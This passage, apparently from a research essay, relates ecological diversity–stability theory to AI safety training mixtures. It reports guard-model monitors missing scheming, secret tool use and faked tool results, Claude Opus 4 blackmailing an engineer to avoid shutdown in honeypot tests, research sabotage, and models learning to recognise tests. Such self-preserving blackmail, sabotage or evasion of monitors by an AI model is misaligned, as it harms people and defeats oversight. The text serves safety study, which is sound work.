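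Cai and colleagues also show that the permitted step size depends on how much the curvature varies between batches of examples. The curvature probably varies more when the data mixes very different sources, so training on such a mixture might need smaller steps.

Step size can also influence what a model learns. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to tell cars from trucks. When training reached the edge of stability, they kept the same step size for one copy and halved it for another. The copy that stayed at the edge learned unusual and mislabelled images faster, and typical and borderline images more slowly. The effect weakened with more classes and may not hold for language models. Still, the derivation with tiny steps leaves out this kind of competition between groups of data.

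### Learners that respond to one another

The objection requires a single fixed loss. If two learners adjust $u$ and $v$, each to reduce its own loss, the effect of $v$ on the first learner's updates comes from one loss and the effect of $u$ on the second learner's updates comes from the other, so the two effects need not match. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) splits the matrix of these effects into a symmetric part, related to gradient descent on a single function, and an antisymmetric part, which does not correspond to any such function.

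*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example in which one learner's gain is the other's loss. In its simplest form, the losses are $uv$ and $-uv$. The pair would circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ forever if its steps were infinitely small. A step of finite size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so at $\eta=0.1$ the pair is about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps. A little self-damping would make the pair spiral inwards instead, which fits the finding that predator–prey pairs are the easiest to stabilize.

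Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated a system closer to May's random communities. Two players repeatedly played a game with 50 moves each and random payoffs, and shifted towards the moves that had done well. When they forgot past rounds quickly and one player's gain was roughly the other's loss, their strategies settled. When they had long memories and their payoffs were unrelated, their strategies tended to cycle or become chaotic. In the most chaotic example, a move could have a probability as low as $10^{-72}$ for a long time and then suddenly be played often.

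Forgetting acts as self-damping here, because it shrinks each player's accumulated preferences every round. Without it, opposed interests did not stabilise play. The most complicated chaos appeared when payoffs were moderately opposed and memories were long, for reasons that Galla and Farmer did not understand. The later *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) found that complex dynamics became more likely as the number of players increased, which is much closer to May's claim.

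Some alignment training has this structure. A developer may train a model against an automated attacker that keeps learning new hostile prompts, or keep updating the scoring model while the main model is trained to score well. Adding another attacker does add variables, so May's question applies. However, the games in these simulations had random payoffs and fixed lists of moves, so they show that such training could fail to settle but not how often it does.

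An algorithm that adjusts the mixture weights during training is a second learner as well. Suppose that a model has a single weight $\theta$ and two sources that pull it in opposite directions:

$$L_1=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,\qquad L_2=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2.$$

With fixed equal shares, training settles at $\theta=0$ and returns there after any disturbance. If an algorithm instead raises the share of whichever source the model currently does worse on, the equal mixture is still stable, though the shares may oscillate before settling. If it raises the share of the source the model does *better* on, even the smallest imbalance grows until one source makes up the whole mixture, and in this case the data sources behave like competing species.

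### What carries over is conflict

For ordinary training on a fixed mixture, then, May's theorem does not transfer directly. The weaker idea behind it does: parts of a system can work against one another, and adding parts creates more opportunities for this. A small training step on source $i$ changes the error on source $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_j\approx-\eta\,w_i\,\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j.$$

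If the product of the two gradients is negative, learning from one source damages what the model has learned from the other. The product is the same in both directions, so to this approximation two sources either help or harm each other, and the stabilizing predator–prey pair cannot occur. Ten sources form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, but only measurement can show how many conflict.

Conflict of this sort leads to a stable compromise, which can serve a source with a small share badly. In the example with one weight, let the first source be ordinary helpfulness data, with 90% of the mixture, and the second be safety data, with 10%. Training settles at $\theta=0.8$, where the error is 0.02 on the helpfulness data and 1.62 on the safety data. The combined error is 0.18, compared with 0.5 for equal shares, so a developer who looked only at combined error would prefer the 90/10 mixture, even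 though it teaches the model almost nothing about safety.

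## How averaging and insurance make diverse systems steadier

May asked whether every population in a community would return to its equilibrium. A farmer who cuts hay from a meadow cares instead about the total amount, because the cattle will eat whatever grew. If the clover does badly one year and the grass does well, the farmer may hardly notice. Total growth can stay steady even when individual species fluctuate, and much of the field evidence that diversity stabilises ecosystems concerns such totals.

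### Averaging

Suppose a system has $n$ parts whose outputs vary equally, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their average combines $n$ variances with $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2\Big)=\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\Big).$$

If ten parts vary independently ($r=0$), their average has 0.10 of the variance of a single part. If each pair has a correlation of $r=0.5$, the average has 0.55 of that variance. Adding more parts then helps very little, because the variance cannot fall below $r\sigma^2$. The average of a thousand parts with a correlation of 0.5 is slightly less steady than the average of two independent ones. Ecologists call this reduction in variance the portfolio effect, because investors spread their money over many shares for the same reason.

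The formula assumes equal shares. When shares are unequal, the effective number of sources replaces $n$. The earlier mixture, with one source at 91% and nine at 1% each, would keep 83% of the variance even if its sources were independent.

In *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology* (1998), Doak, Bigger and colleagues pointed out that most studies that found diversity increased stability had measured how much a total, such as plant mass, varied over time. They argued that the stability of such a total "will essentially always rise" with the number of species, even if the species hardly affect one another. A simple simulation fitted to Tilman's grassland suggested that averaging could explain a substantial part of his result. They proposed that ecologists use averaging as a baseline and attribute to interactions between species only the stability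 that averaging doesn't explain.

Alignment tests need a similar baseline, because a score averaged over fifty test topics will usually be steadier than one averaged over five, whatever the model has learned. Anyone who widens the training data and the test set together may mistake this added steadiness for an effect of the training.

### How variance changes with abundance

Tilman, Lehman and Bristow replied in the same year that the effect is not inevitable, because it depends on how the variance of a population changes with its average size. Tilman (1999), in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, sets out the argument step by step. A meadow has limited room, so each species becomes scarcer as others join. Let the variance of species $i$ depend on its average mass $m_i$ as

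$$\sigma_i^2=c\,m_i^{\,z},$$

where $c$ and $z$ are constants. If $N$ equally common, independent species share a fixed total mass $m$, each has a mass of $m/N$, and the variance of the total is

$$N\,c\left(\frac{m}{N}\right)^{z}=c\,m^{z}N^{1-z}.$$

Tilman defines stability as the average divided by the standard deviation. Compared with a single species of the same total mass, the community's stability is therefore

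$$\frac{S_N}{S_1}=N^{(z-1)/2}.$$

At $z=2$, a population half the size has swings half as large, and stability grows as $\sqrt{N}$, as in the first formula when $r=0$. At $z=1$, adding species makes no difference. That would happen if each plant lived or died independently of the others, since a thousand plants would then average out equally well whether they belonged to one species or ten. Below $z=1$, adding species makes the total less steady.

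Tilman reports values of about 1.2 to 1.4 for his Minnesota plots, and averages of 1.5 for 263 species of moth and 1.8 for 97 species of aphid. So Doak and colleagues were right that averaging stabilises most real communities, but this depends on how populations fluctuate, which ecologists had to measure. In training, we don't know how much less reliable a lesson becomes when examples from a new source replace some of its own. If reliability falls steeply, ten lessons with few examples each may together be no steadier than one lesson with many.

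### Insurance

Averaging makes a total steadier but no larger. In *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*, Yachi and Loreau (1999) described conditions under which diversity makes an ecosystem's output both steadier and larger, and called this the insurance hypothesis. In their model, each species' output rises and falls as the environment changes. They considered two extreme ways in which these outputs might determine the ecosystem's output. Either all species count equally and the ecosystem produces their average, or the species that does best under the current conditions takes over completely and the ecosystem produces what that species produces.

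Suppose each species' output in any year is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others. A single species' output then has an average of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.083.

| Ten species | Average output | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All count equally | 0.50 | 0.0083 |
| The best one takes over each year | 0.91 | 0.0069 |
| The worst one takes over each year | 0.09 | 0.0069 |

Variability falls by about the same factor in every row, but the average rises only if the best species takes over. When it does, the average with $n$ species is $n/(n+1)$, so four species reach 0.80 and the gain levels off quickly. The third row, which is not part of Yachi and Loreau's model, describes an ecosystem exactly as steady as the one in the second row but about a tenth as productive. Low variance alone therefore does not prove that insurance is working.

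Both benefits require species that respond differently to change. If all ten had their good and bad years together, the best would be no better than any other. The higher average also requires the best performer to become dominant when conditions change, which *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* presents as a hypothesis. In a meadow, this happens through growth, as when a drought-tolerant species spreads in dry years and uses the light and water that others leave. A trained model has no such process. It has to select among the behaviours it has learned using the prompt, and it may fail to produce the right one even though it has learned it.

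Loreau and de Mazancourt (2013), in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability*, modelled competitors that differ only in how they respond to the environment. They found that these differences steadied the total, while competition on balance destabilised it. The environment's contribution to the squared variability of the total is proportional to $r+(1-r)/n$, with $r$ now the average correlation between the species' responses. Stronger competition often made the populations less synchronised, since a species can grow when its rivals shrink, but it also made each of them fluctuate more, and these two effects cancelled exactly in the total. Competition also reduced total mass, which left the total more exposed to chance births and deaths. By the same reasoning, a conflict between two data sources is not evidence that they insure each other.

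In *Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance*, more diverse communities of marine bacteria had higher average abundance and production under changing conditions, and their production varied less. The researchers did not test whether differences between the species' needs caused this. *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places* estimates the insurance effect, which is the gain in average functioning that comes from different species mattering at different times and places. Over 18 years in a grassland experiment, this gain made up 19% of the net effect of diversity, mostly through changes over time.

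### The Cedar Creek experiment

In Tilman's study of more than 200 Minnesota plots, diversity varied because the plots had received different amounts of nitrogen, so critics could attribute the results to something other than the number of species. Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) controlled the number directly in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, they sowed 168 plots, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 perennial plant species, drawn at random for each plot from a pool of 18. Every plot received the same total weight of seed, divided equally among its species, much as a developer divides a fixed budget among data sources.

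The researchers weeded the plots three or four times a year and burned them every spring. Each August from 1996 to 2005, they clipped strips of vegetation, then dried and weighed them. Rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade, so the plants grew in different conditions from year to year. The researchers again measured stability as the average divided by the standard deviation, after removing each plot's long-term trend.

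Plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. Individual species, however, were less stable when more species were planted alongside them. Both relationships were statistically significant (P < 0.0001).

Tilman and colleagues attribute the steadier total to two things. The first is averaging, since $z$ was 1.60. At that value, the formula predicts that 16 equally common, independent species would be $16^{0.3}$, or 2.3, times as stable as one. The measured figure was only 1.7 times, perhaps because a few species usually make up most of the plant mass in a real meadow. The second is that mixed plots grew more. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species averaged 180% more plant mass than those with one, and a larger average raises this measure of stability even if the swings stay the same size.

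The experiment did not confirm that when one species declines, another makes up for it. If such compensation explained the effect of diversity, the summed covariances between species should have become more negative as species were added, but they showed no such trend (P = 0.36). In the older plots, Tilman found that covariances were negative on average, at about a fifth of the size of the summed variances, so some compensation did occur. But it weakened with diversity in three of the four fields. Cedar Creek is therefore good evidence for the portfolio effect but little evidence that better-suited species take over.

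This evidence also concerns variation over many years. In an earlier experiment that Tilman and colleagues discuss, researchers imposed an eight-week drought, and diverse plots lost the same proportion of their plant mass as less diverse plots. A developer worried about one sudden change, such as the first release of an assistant that can use software tools, might learn more from the drought experiment.

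### Whether this answers May

Tilman's equations also give the stability of one species inside a community. If total mass stays fixed, it changes by a factor of

$$N^{\,z/2-1}.$$

For any $z$ between 1 and 2, adding species makes each species less stable but their total more stable. At $z=1.60$, a species that shares its plot with 15 others is 0.57 times as stable as it would be alone. May's theorem was about the separate populations, while field ecologists had mostly measured the total, so they could both be right. May had suggested this in 1973, in the "Afterthoughts" to his book, but Tilman recounts that other ecologists overlooked it.

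This reconciles the two sides only partly. In the equations, competition limits the total mass, but the species fluctuate independently. Each species fluctuates more relative to its size because it is scarcer, whereas May's communities become unstable because populations respond to one another's fluctuations. The lower steadiness of individual species at Cedar Creek therefore fits May's conclusion but doesn't test his explanation. May also studied a different kind of stability, which is whether populations return after a tiny push, while variability over a decade also depends on the weather. Loreau and de Mazancourt think the contrast between totals and single species only seems to resolve the debate and leaves theorists with more questions than answers.

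The contrast matters for language models because good answers to ten people don't make up for giving another person dangerous medical advice. If more varied training steadied a model's average score across topics but made it less predictable on each one, the developer would see an improvement, while a user who asks only about medicine would be worse off. Averaging protects that user only if several parts of the system contribute to the same decision.

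### Five guards with the same blind spots

One way to do this is to have several guard models judge the same conversation. A guard model reads a conversation between a user and an assistant and estimates how likely it is to be unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested such a group on failures its members had never seen. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

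Existing guard models have learned from vast collections of safety data, so it is hard to find a failure that is really new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a deliberately restricted set. They took prompts from a public dataset of conversations, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model grade the harm. This gave them 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, from which they had kept out seven kinds of failure:

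- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, for instance by putting a harmful request in code
- pretending that a missing or failed software tool had worked
- using tools secretly, for instance to email a user's data to someone else
- writing code with security flaws
- scheming, where the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it
- extreme flattery
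- subtly steering users into choices that harm them

A model that checked samples of the training data found few examples of these failures, and Feng and colleagues attributed most of the apparent matches to the checker's errors. Steering of users had the highest rate of apparent matches, at 7.8%. The guards also caught this failure best, so it may have been less new to them than the others.

A guard that flags everything catches every failure, so guards need to be compared at the same rate of false alarms. Feng and colleagues set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged. The results below are for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

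| Kind of failure | One guard | Five guards | One guard with two novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, but familiar from training | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Pretending a tool worked | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Secret tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
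| Steering users | 82.7% | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 37.1% | 45.7% |

The group's score for a conversation was the highest of the five guards' scores, which resembles Yachi and Loreau's case in which the best-suited species takes over. If each guard had caught every kind of failure at the single guard's rate, and the five had missed independently, at least one of them would have caught 62% on average across the eight rows. That overestimates what the group could catch, because taking the highest of five scores also produces more false alarms, and the threshold has to rise to compensate. Still, the five guards together caught 37.1%, slightly less than one guard alone.

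Feng and colleagues explain that the members' outputs were highly correlated, so the group behaved much like a single guard. They give no figure for the correlation. The small deficit probably means little, since the group was slightly ahead with another base model, Qwen2.5 7B, at 33.5% against 32.0%. The four extra guards brought little improvement with either base model.

Separately trained copies give little insurance because they share the causes of their mistakes. Write the error of guard $i$ on a conversation as $s+e_i$, where $s$ is common to all the guards and $e_i$ comes from the accidents of one training run. The average error of $n$ guards has variance

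$$\mathrm{Var}(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{n}.$$

This is the portfolio formula again, with $r$ as the shared part of the variance. Training another copy reduces only the second term. All five guards started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same kind of data, in which tool calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe". All five can therefore easily learn to treat tool calls as harmless. Taking the highest score instead of the average does not help when all five scores are low.

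Adding a different kind of monitor worked better. The two novelty detectors estimate how unusual a conversation is, not whether it is harmful. One measures how badly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The other measures how far the guard's internal representation of the conversation is from those of safe training examples. Adding both raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. We would expect this from response diversity, because a detector of unusual text can flag a failure that the guard has wrongly learned to accept. The result also fits Tieman and Markou's finding that pairs of models whose answers differed more shared fewer errors.

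The detectors raised many false alarms, since most unusual conversations are not harmful. With both in use, the monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations in Swahili. With only the second detector, it flagged 98.4%, but this fell to 7.6% once Feng and colleagues had shown the detector just 20 Swahili examples, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. The benefit also varied by model, and on the larger Gemma 2 27B the two detectors together added only 0.4 percentage points. Diversity provides no insurance when no member of the group is suited to the new conditions. On insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools, every monitor Feng and colleagues tried had recall below 20%.

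Guards are classifiers that each return a number, so they are easy to combine. An assistant writes replies, and a developer cannot average five replies into a safer one. The five guards also shared the same data sources, so the comparison was between one training run and several. Feng and colleagues tested more varied training data separately, with mixed results. An assistant trained on a varied mixture has only one set of weights, so developers need to test it in situations that none of its sources covered to find out whether variety protects it.

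## Whether varied safety training covers situations it did not include

The usual argument for training a single assistant on varied safety data is that variety affects which rule the model learns from its examples, rather than providing averaging or insurance.

### The coverage argument

The argument has three premises:

1. A narrow set of examples fits many different rules, and these rules disagree about situations outside the set.
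2. If a feature that should make no difference varies while the right answer stays the same, rules that depend on this feature stop fitting the examples.
3. Examples close to the boundary between right and wrong answers eliminate rules that put the boundary in the wrong place.

If all three hold, a sufficiently varied training set leaves mostly rules that also work in new situations.

A small calculation shows how little a narrow set settles. Suppose that requests are either harmful or harmless, and also differ in $k$ yes-or-no features that should not matter, such as whether the prompt lists any software tools. There are then $2^{k+1}$ kinds of request, and a rule has to assign "refuse" or "comply" to each. If all $k$ features stay fixed throughout training, the examples settle only two of these answers, and the number of rules that fit them perfectly is

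$$2^{\,2^{k+1}-2}.$$

With one feature, 4 rules fit the narrow data, and with three features, 16,384 do. The 4 include "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests unless there are tools". A few training examples with tools would rule out the second. Training doesn't choose among the fitting rules at random, so a model may learn the right one anyway, but the narrow data doesn't ensure it.

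The post *Broadening the training set for alignment* states the argument most fully, using the example of a neural network that learned to recognise everyday objects, including forks. If its training images show forks with three and five tines, a familiar fork under a new light is barely a new situation. A fork with four tines is new but lies between the training examples, while one with two or six tines lies outside their range on the feature that matters most. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is far from all of them. The author thinks that training a chatbot and hoping it will be fit to run the world is about as big a leap.

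The author suggests two remedies. One is to decide in advance whether a thing with two tines counts as a fork, and to include such edge cases in training. The other is to vary features that should not matter, for example by giving some of the forks patterned surfaces. A 2016 project, *CAD2RL*, did this for robot flight. Its simulator varied the wall colours, lighting and furniture, which greatly helped the network fly in the real world.

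For a language model, an edge case might be a user who argues convincingly that the model should copy its own weights out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Training might vary the conversation's length, setting and details. The author expects that a small proportion of such examples could help, and that most training could stay as it is. They also think this could backfire. If the rest of training rewards seeking power, a few examples may teach the model to conclude that it is only a helpful assistant, but it may reject that conclusion when it later reasons about its goals.

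### Choosing what to vary

One reader of the post objected that nobody knows which features to vary. Features are easy to list for forks, but a conversation is a long sequence of words with no obvious dimensions. The reader had asked researchers about this for a couple of years and had not heard of a good way to think about it. They also worried that the space of possible inputs is so large that even slightly broader training would leave the examples far too sparse.

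Thin coverage is probably the smaller problem. Twenty yes-or-no features have over a million combinations, far more than ten thousand examples can include. But if a developer sets each feature at random, each value still appears in about five thousand examples. A rule that makes an exception when tools are present would give the wrong answer to about half of the harmful requests, so training would correct it. Only rules that depend on rare combinations of features would go uncorrected.

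But a developer can't randomise a feature that nobody has thought of. The post's author conceded this, saying they did not know what the dimensions are and doubted that anyone did. A model might represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training for honesty could mainly strengthen the latter kind.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection but also offers a partial solution. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, then measured how much each copy's adherence to the other values changed. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how much training on one affected the other (rank correlation 0.05). The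 similarity of the model's internal activations when it applied the two values predicted this much better (0.45, where the best possible score was about 0.89). A developer can compute the similarity of activations before training on any of the values.

Liu and colleagues also trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values. The more similar the activations for the values in a set, the better the model held to those values after a bad answer was inserted earlier in the conversation (correlation 0.43). Teaching a model a wider range of *values* may therefore make it hold to them less well. The coverage argument is instead for teaching each value in a wider range of situations.

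### What Claude 4's training left out

Anthropic did not notice that it had failed to vary one feature until the model misbehaved. It tests models with honeypots, which are fictional situations that give a model a tempting opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs.

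Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this kind of behaviour came mostly from the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety training, though they also considered whether some part of training had rewarded it by accident. When they repeated a scaled-down version of that safety training on a smaller model, misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon stopped falling. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name should make no difference. They think the change of name detached the model from the character that safety training had taught it.

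Models from other developers have a similar weakness. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in different contexts. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that only described the model as an agent changed refusal rates by between −2 and +8 percentage points. Listing tools, while still asking for an ordinary written reply, lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points. The models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but a request had to register as considerably more harmful before a model refused it.

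*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared requests in chat with matching requests that named specific tools. Models made an unsafe tool call for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat, depending on the model. An explicit safety reminder in the system prompt reduced unsafe calls but did not eliminate them. For the worst model, Qwen3-14B, the rate fell from 63% under neutral instructions to 39%.

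Neither of these experiments varied the training data, so they cannot show whether a lack of tool examples caused the gap. Chat-only training sometimes carries over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), refusal training on plain text without tool calls lowered harmful tool use by 20, 55 and 62 points in three models. The same method did not transfer cleanly to other models, and each result came from a single run.

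*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates two requirements for safety training: the model has to behave well in new situations, and it has to behave well with a new scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools or memory. The paper treats the second as more neglected, which fits what happened with Claude 4.

### The same requests in new surroundings

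To test whether variety would help, Kutasov and colleagues trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. In the baseline environments, a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, usually with no system prompt or a short one. For the varied version, the researchers left the user messages unchanged but added tool definitions that were never useful for the request and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The model still only talked to a user and never acted on its own.

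Mixing these environments with the plain ones made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The researchers call the gain small but significant, although they write in their introduction that the mixing reduced misalignment "substantially".

The baseline already covered varied topics, so a developer who counted topics would have judged it diverse. But its effective number of sources, measured by format, was close to one. Adding more kinds of harmful request might have done little to change that, much as adding species did not help Pennekamp's bottles resist warming.

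The experiment tests the coverage argument only as a whole. Unused tools are a feature to ignore, as in the second premise. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. Those are edge cases, as in the third premise, and they also make the task harder. The researchers added the tools and these prompts together, so we can't tell which helped. Honeypots also have tools and elaborate system prompts, so the new environments looked more like the test, even though the model's task was different. As with Bukharin and colleagues' varied instruction sets, part of the gain may come from making the test more familiar.

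### Training near the test and far from it

The supervised experiments produced much larger effects. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios very similar to the honeypots. They used Claude to generate these scenarios and kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave.

The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant refused the bait in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bait. Results were similar when they cut several of these datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

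The third approach used training data that was less like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the assistant advises a *user* who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automatic defences affect more of the network before a human has to approve. Claude declines to name a figure, suggests ways to speed up human approval, and says the decision should involve the operations teams and the company's leadership.

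| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour, average of three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about 1/28 of the text. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which is a broader audit, the model trained on the advice data also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour of the models compared.

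Training on scenarios similar to a test can improve the test score without much improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training reduced blackmail but not misbehaviour in the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Haiku 4.5 and every later Claude model have had perfect scores on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalisation because Anthropic trained it on the same kind of scenario. Later models did not have that training, so their scores are stronger evidence.

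These results raise a problem for the post about forks, because its author wanted to include high-stakes edge cases, which are much like near-test scenarios. In the comments, a reader pointed out that Sonnet 4.5's training had also made the model more likely to notice when someone was testing it. The author agreed that this looked like bad news and guessed that the model had learned to recognise the examples as tests because they were too few and too similar in form.

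### Variety, quality and distance

Most of the large differences in the table come from the quality of the responses rather than the variety of the data. Adding ethical reasoning reduced the rate from 15% to 3% on the same type of scenario. In the advice dataset, Claude had rewritten each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. The questions still covered just as many dilemmas, so variety can't have helped much without good answers. When the researchers left out a similar rewrite of the questions, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error.

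Distance from the test does not seem to be an advantage in itself either. Before the rewriting step, the researchers had produced the advice responses in much the same way as the better near-test responses, by adding instructions and then deleting them. The result was 19% for the advice data and 3% for the near-test data. The comparison is rough because the near-test set was about ten times larger, but it gives no reason to think that distant data improves honeypot results more when the responses are of similar quality. The better reason to prefer distant data is that success on the honeypots is then stronger evidence about behaviour in untested situations.

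The advice data was also closer to the honeypots than it looks. It differed in format and in who had to act, but the researchers started their pipeline by summarising the behaviour that worried them (a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests) and asking for principles relevant to it. They had found the relevant feature by watching a model fail. This works for known failures, but it doesn't answer the objection that developers can't list the features that will matter next.

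An experiment outside Anthropic had a similar result. *SIGMA* (2026) trained models on single exchanges about alignment dilemmas, with no tools, and their average rate of agentic misalignment fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Training on STAR-1, a carefully curated safety dataset, reduced it only to 27.2%. Training on conversations can therefore improve how models other than Anthropic's act as agents, though here too the datasets differ in more than their variety.

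Anthropic also trained on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In a separate series of experiments, a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. To vary the documents, Claude first listed about a hundred types, then split them into several thousand subtypes and drafted several documents for each. The researchers had to forbid names such as Chen and Sarah because they kept recurring. The most effective documents either imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, and the researchers believe that the variety of formats helped.

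The gains from documents, well-reasoned conversations and varied environments added to one another, and the gains from the first two lasted through further reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse alignment data matters. It is only partial evidence, because each addition also brought more training and another good source of data. A fairer test would compare the combination with an equal amount of data from the best source alone. Feng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of variety with their guard models, and found that variety helped with only some kinds of unseen failure.

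Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their honeypots test a few specific scenarios, and that neither these nor the audit can rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models. The methods might work less well on more capable models, and other companies' models might respond differently. The researchers do not fully understand why several of the methods work, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

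Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI have since tried something similar. They replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as honesty and openness to correction, across 12 domains. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It did better on a test of deceptive tool use, although the added data had not specifically trained good behaviour with tools. It also refused more often on alignment tests, in 23.9% of responses compared with 13.2%. Refusals do not explain the whole gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations where both models answered.

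In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven, so varied conversations were not enough without the right reward. Broad gains also did not require varied topics. When the researchers limited the added conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including one on cheating at impossible coding tasks.

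## Separating the effect of variety from the effect of one good source

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model only on conversations about health. If that was enough to improve its behaviour in unrelated areas, the other eleven domains in their full mixture may have contributed little. The same doubt applies to any successful mixture, because a mixture of many sources is more likely to include an unusually good one, and that source alone may explain the success.

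### Huston's objection

In 1997, the ecologist Michael Huston raised the same doubt about diversity experiments. He pointed out that researchers who vary the number of species often vary something else too, which he called a hidden treatment. For example, when researchers draw species at random, a plot with more species is more likely to contain the most productive species in the pool. If that species takes over, the plot will produce a lot whatever else grows there.

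At Cedar Creek, each plot's species came from a pool of 18. A plot with one species had a 1 in 18 chance (6%) of containing the most productive one, while a plot with 16 had a 16 in 18 chance (89%). Average plant mass would therefore rise with the number of species even if the most productive species in each plot displaced all the others.

Some ecologists count this as a real benefit of diversity, and it is one for a farmer who doesn't know which species is best. A developer can often find out which source is best by training on one at a time and comparing the results. If a single source accounts for the gain, it should probably get the whole budget.

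### Complementarity and selection

In 2001, Michel Loreau and Andy Hector published a way to separate the two explanations. Let $M_i$ be the yield of species $i$ when it grows alone, and $p_i$ its share of the seed in a mixture of $N$ species. If it made no difference to a plant which species its neighbours belonged to, species $i$ would yield $p_iM_i$ in the mixture. Write $\Delta R_i$ for the fraction of $M_i$ that it actually yields, minus $p_i$. The mixture's total gain over the expected yield is then

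$$\Delta Y=\sum_i \Delta R_i M_i = N\,\overline{\Delta R}\;\overline{M}+N\,\mathrm{cov}(\Delta R, M).$$

The first term, the complementarity effect, is positive when species yield more in the mixture, on average, than their shares predict. The second, the selection effect, is positive when the species that exceed that prediction are also the ones that yield most alone.

Suppose species A yields 100 alone and species B yields 50. A half-and-half plot should yield 50 + 25 = 75. The table shows three other possible outcomes.

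| Yield of A | Yield of B | Total | Gain over 75 | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 90 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
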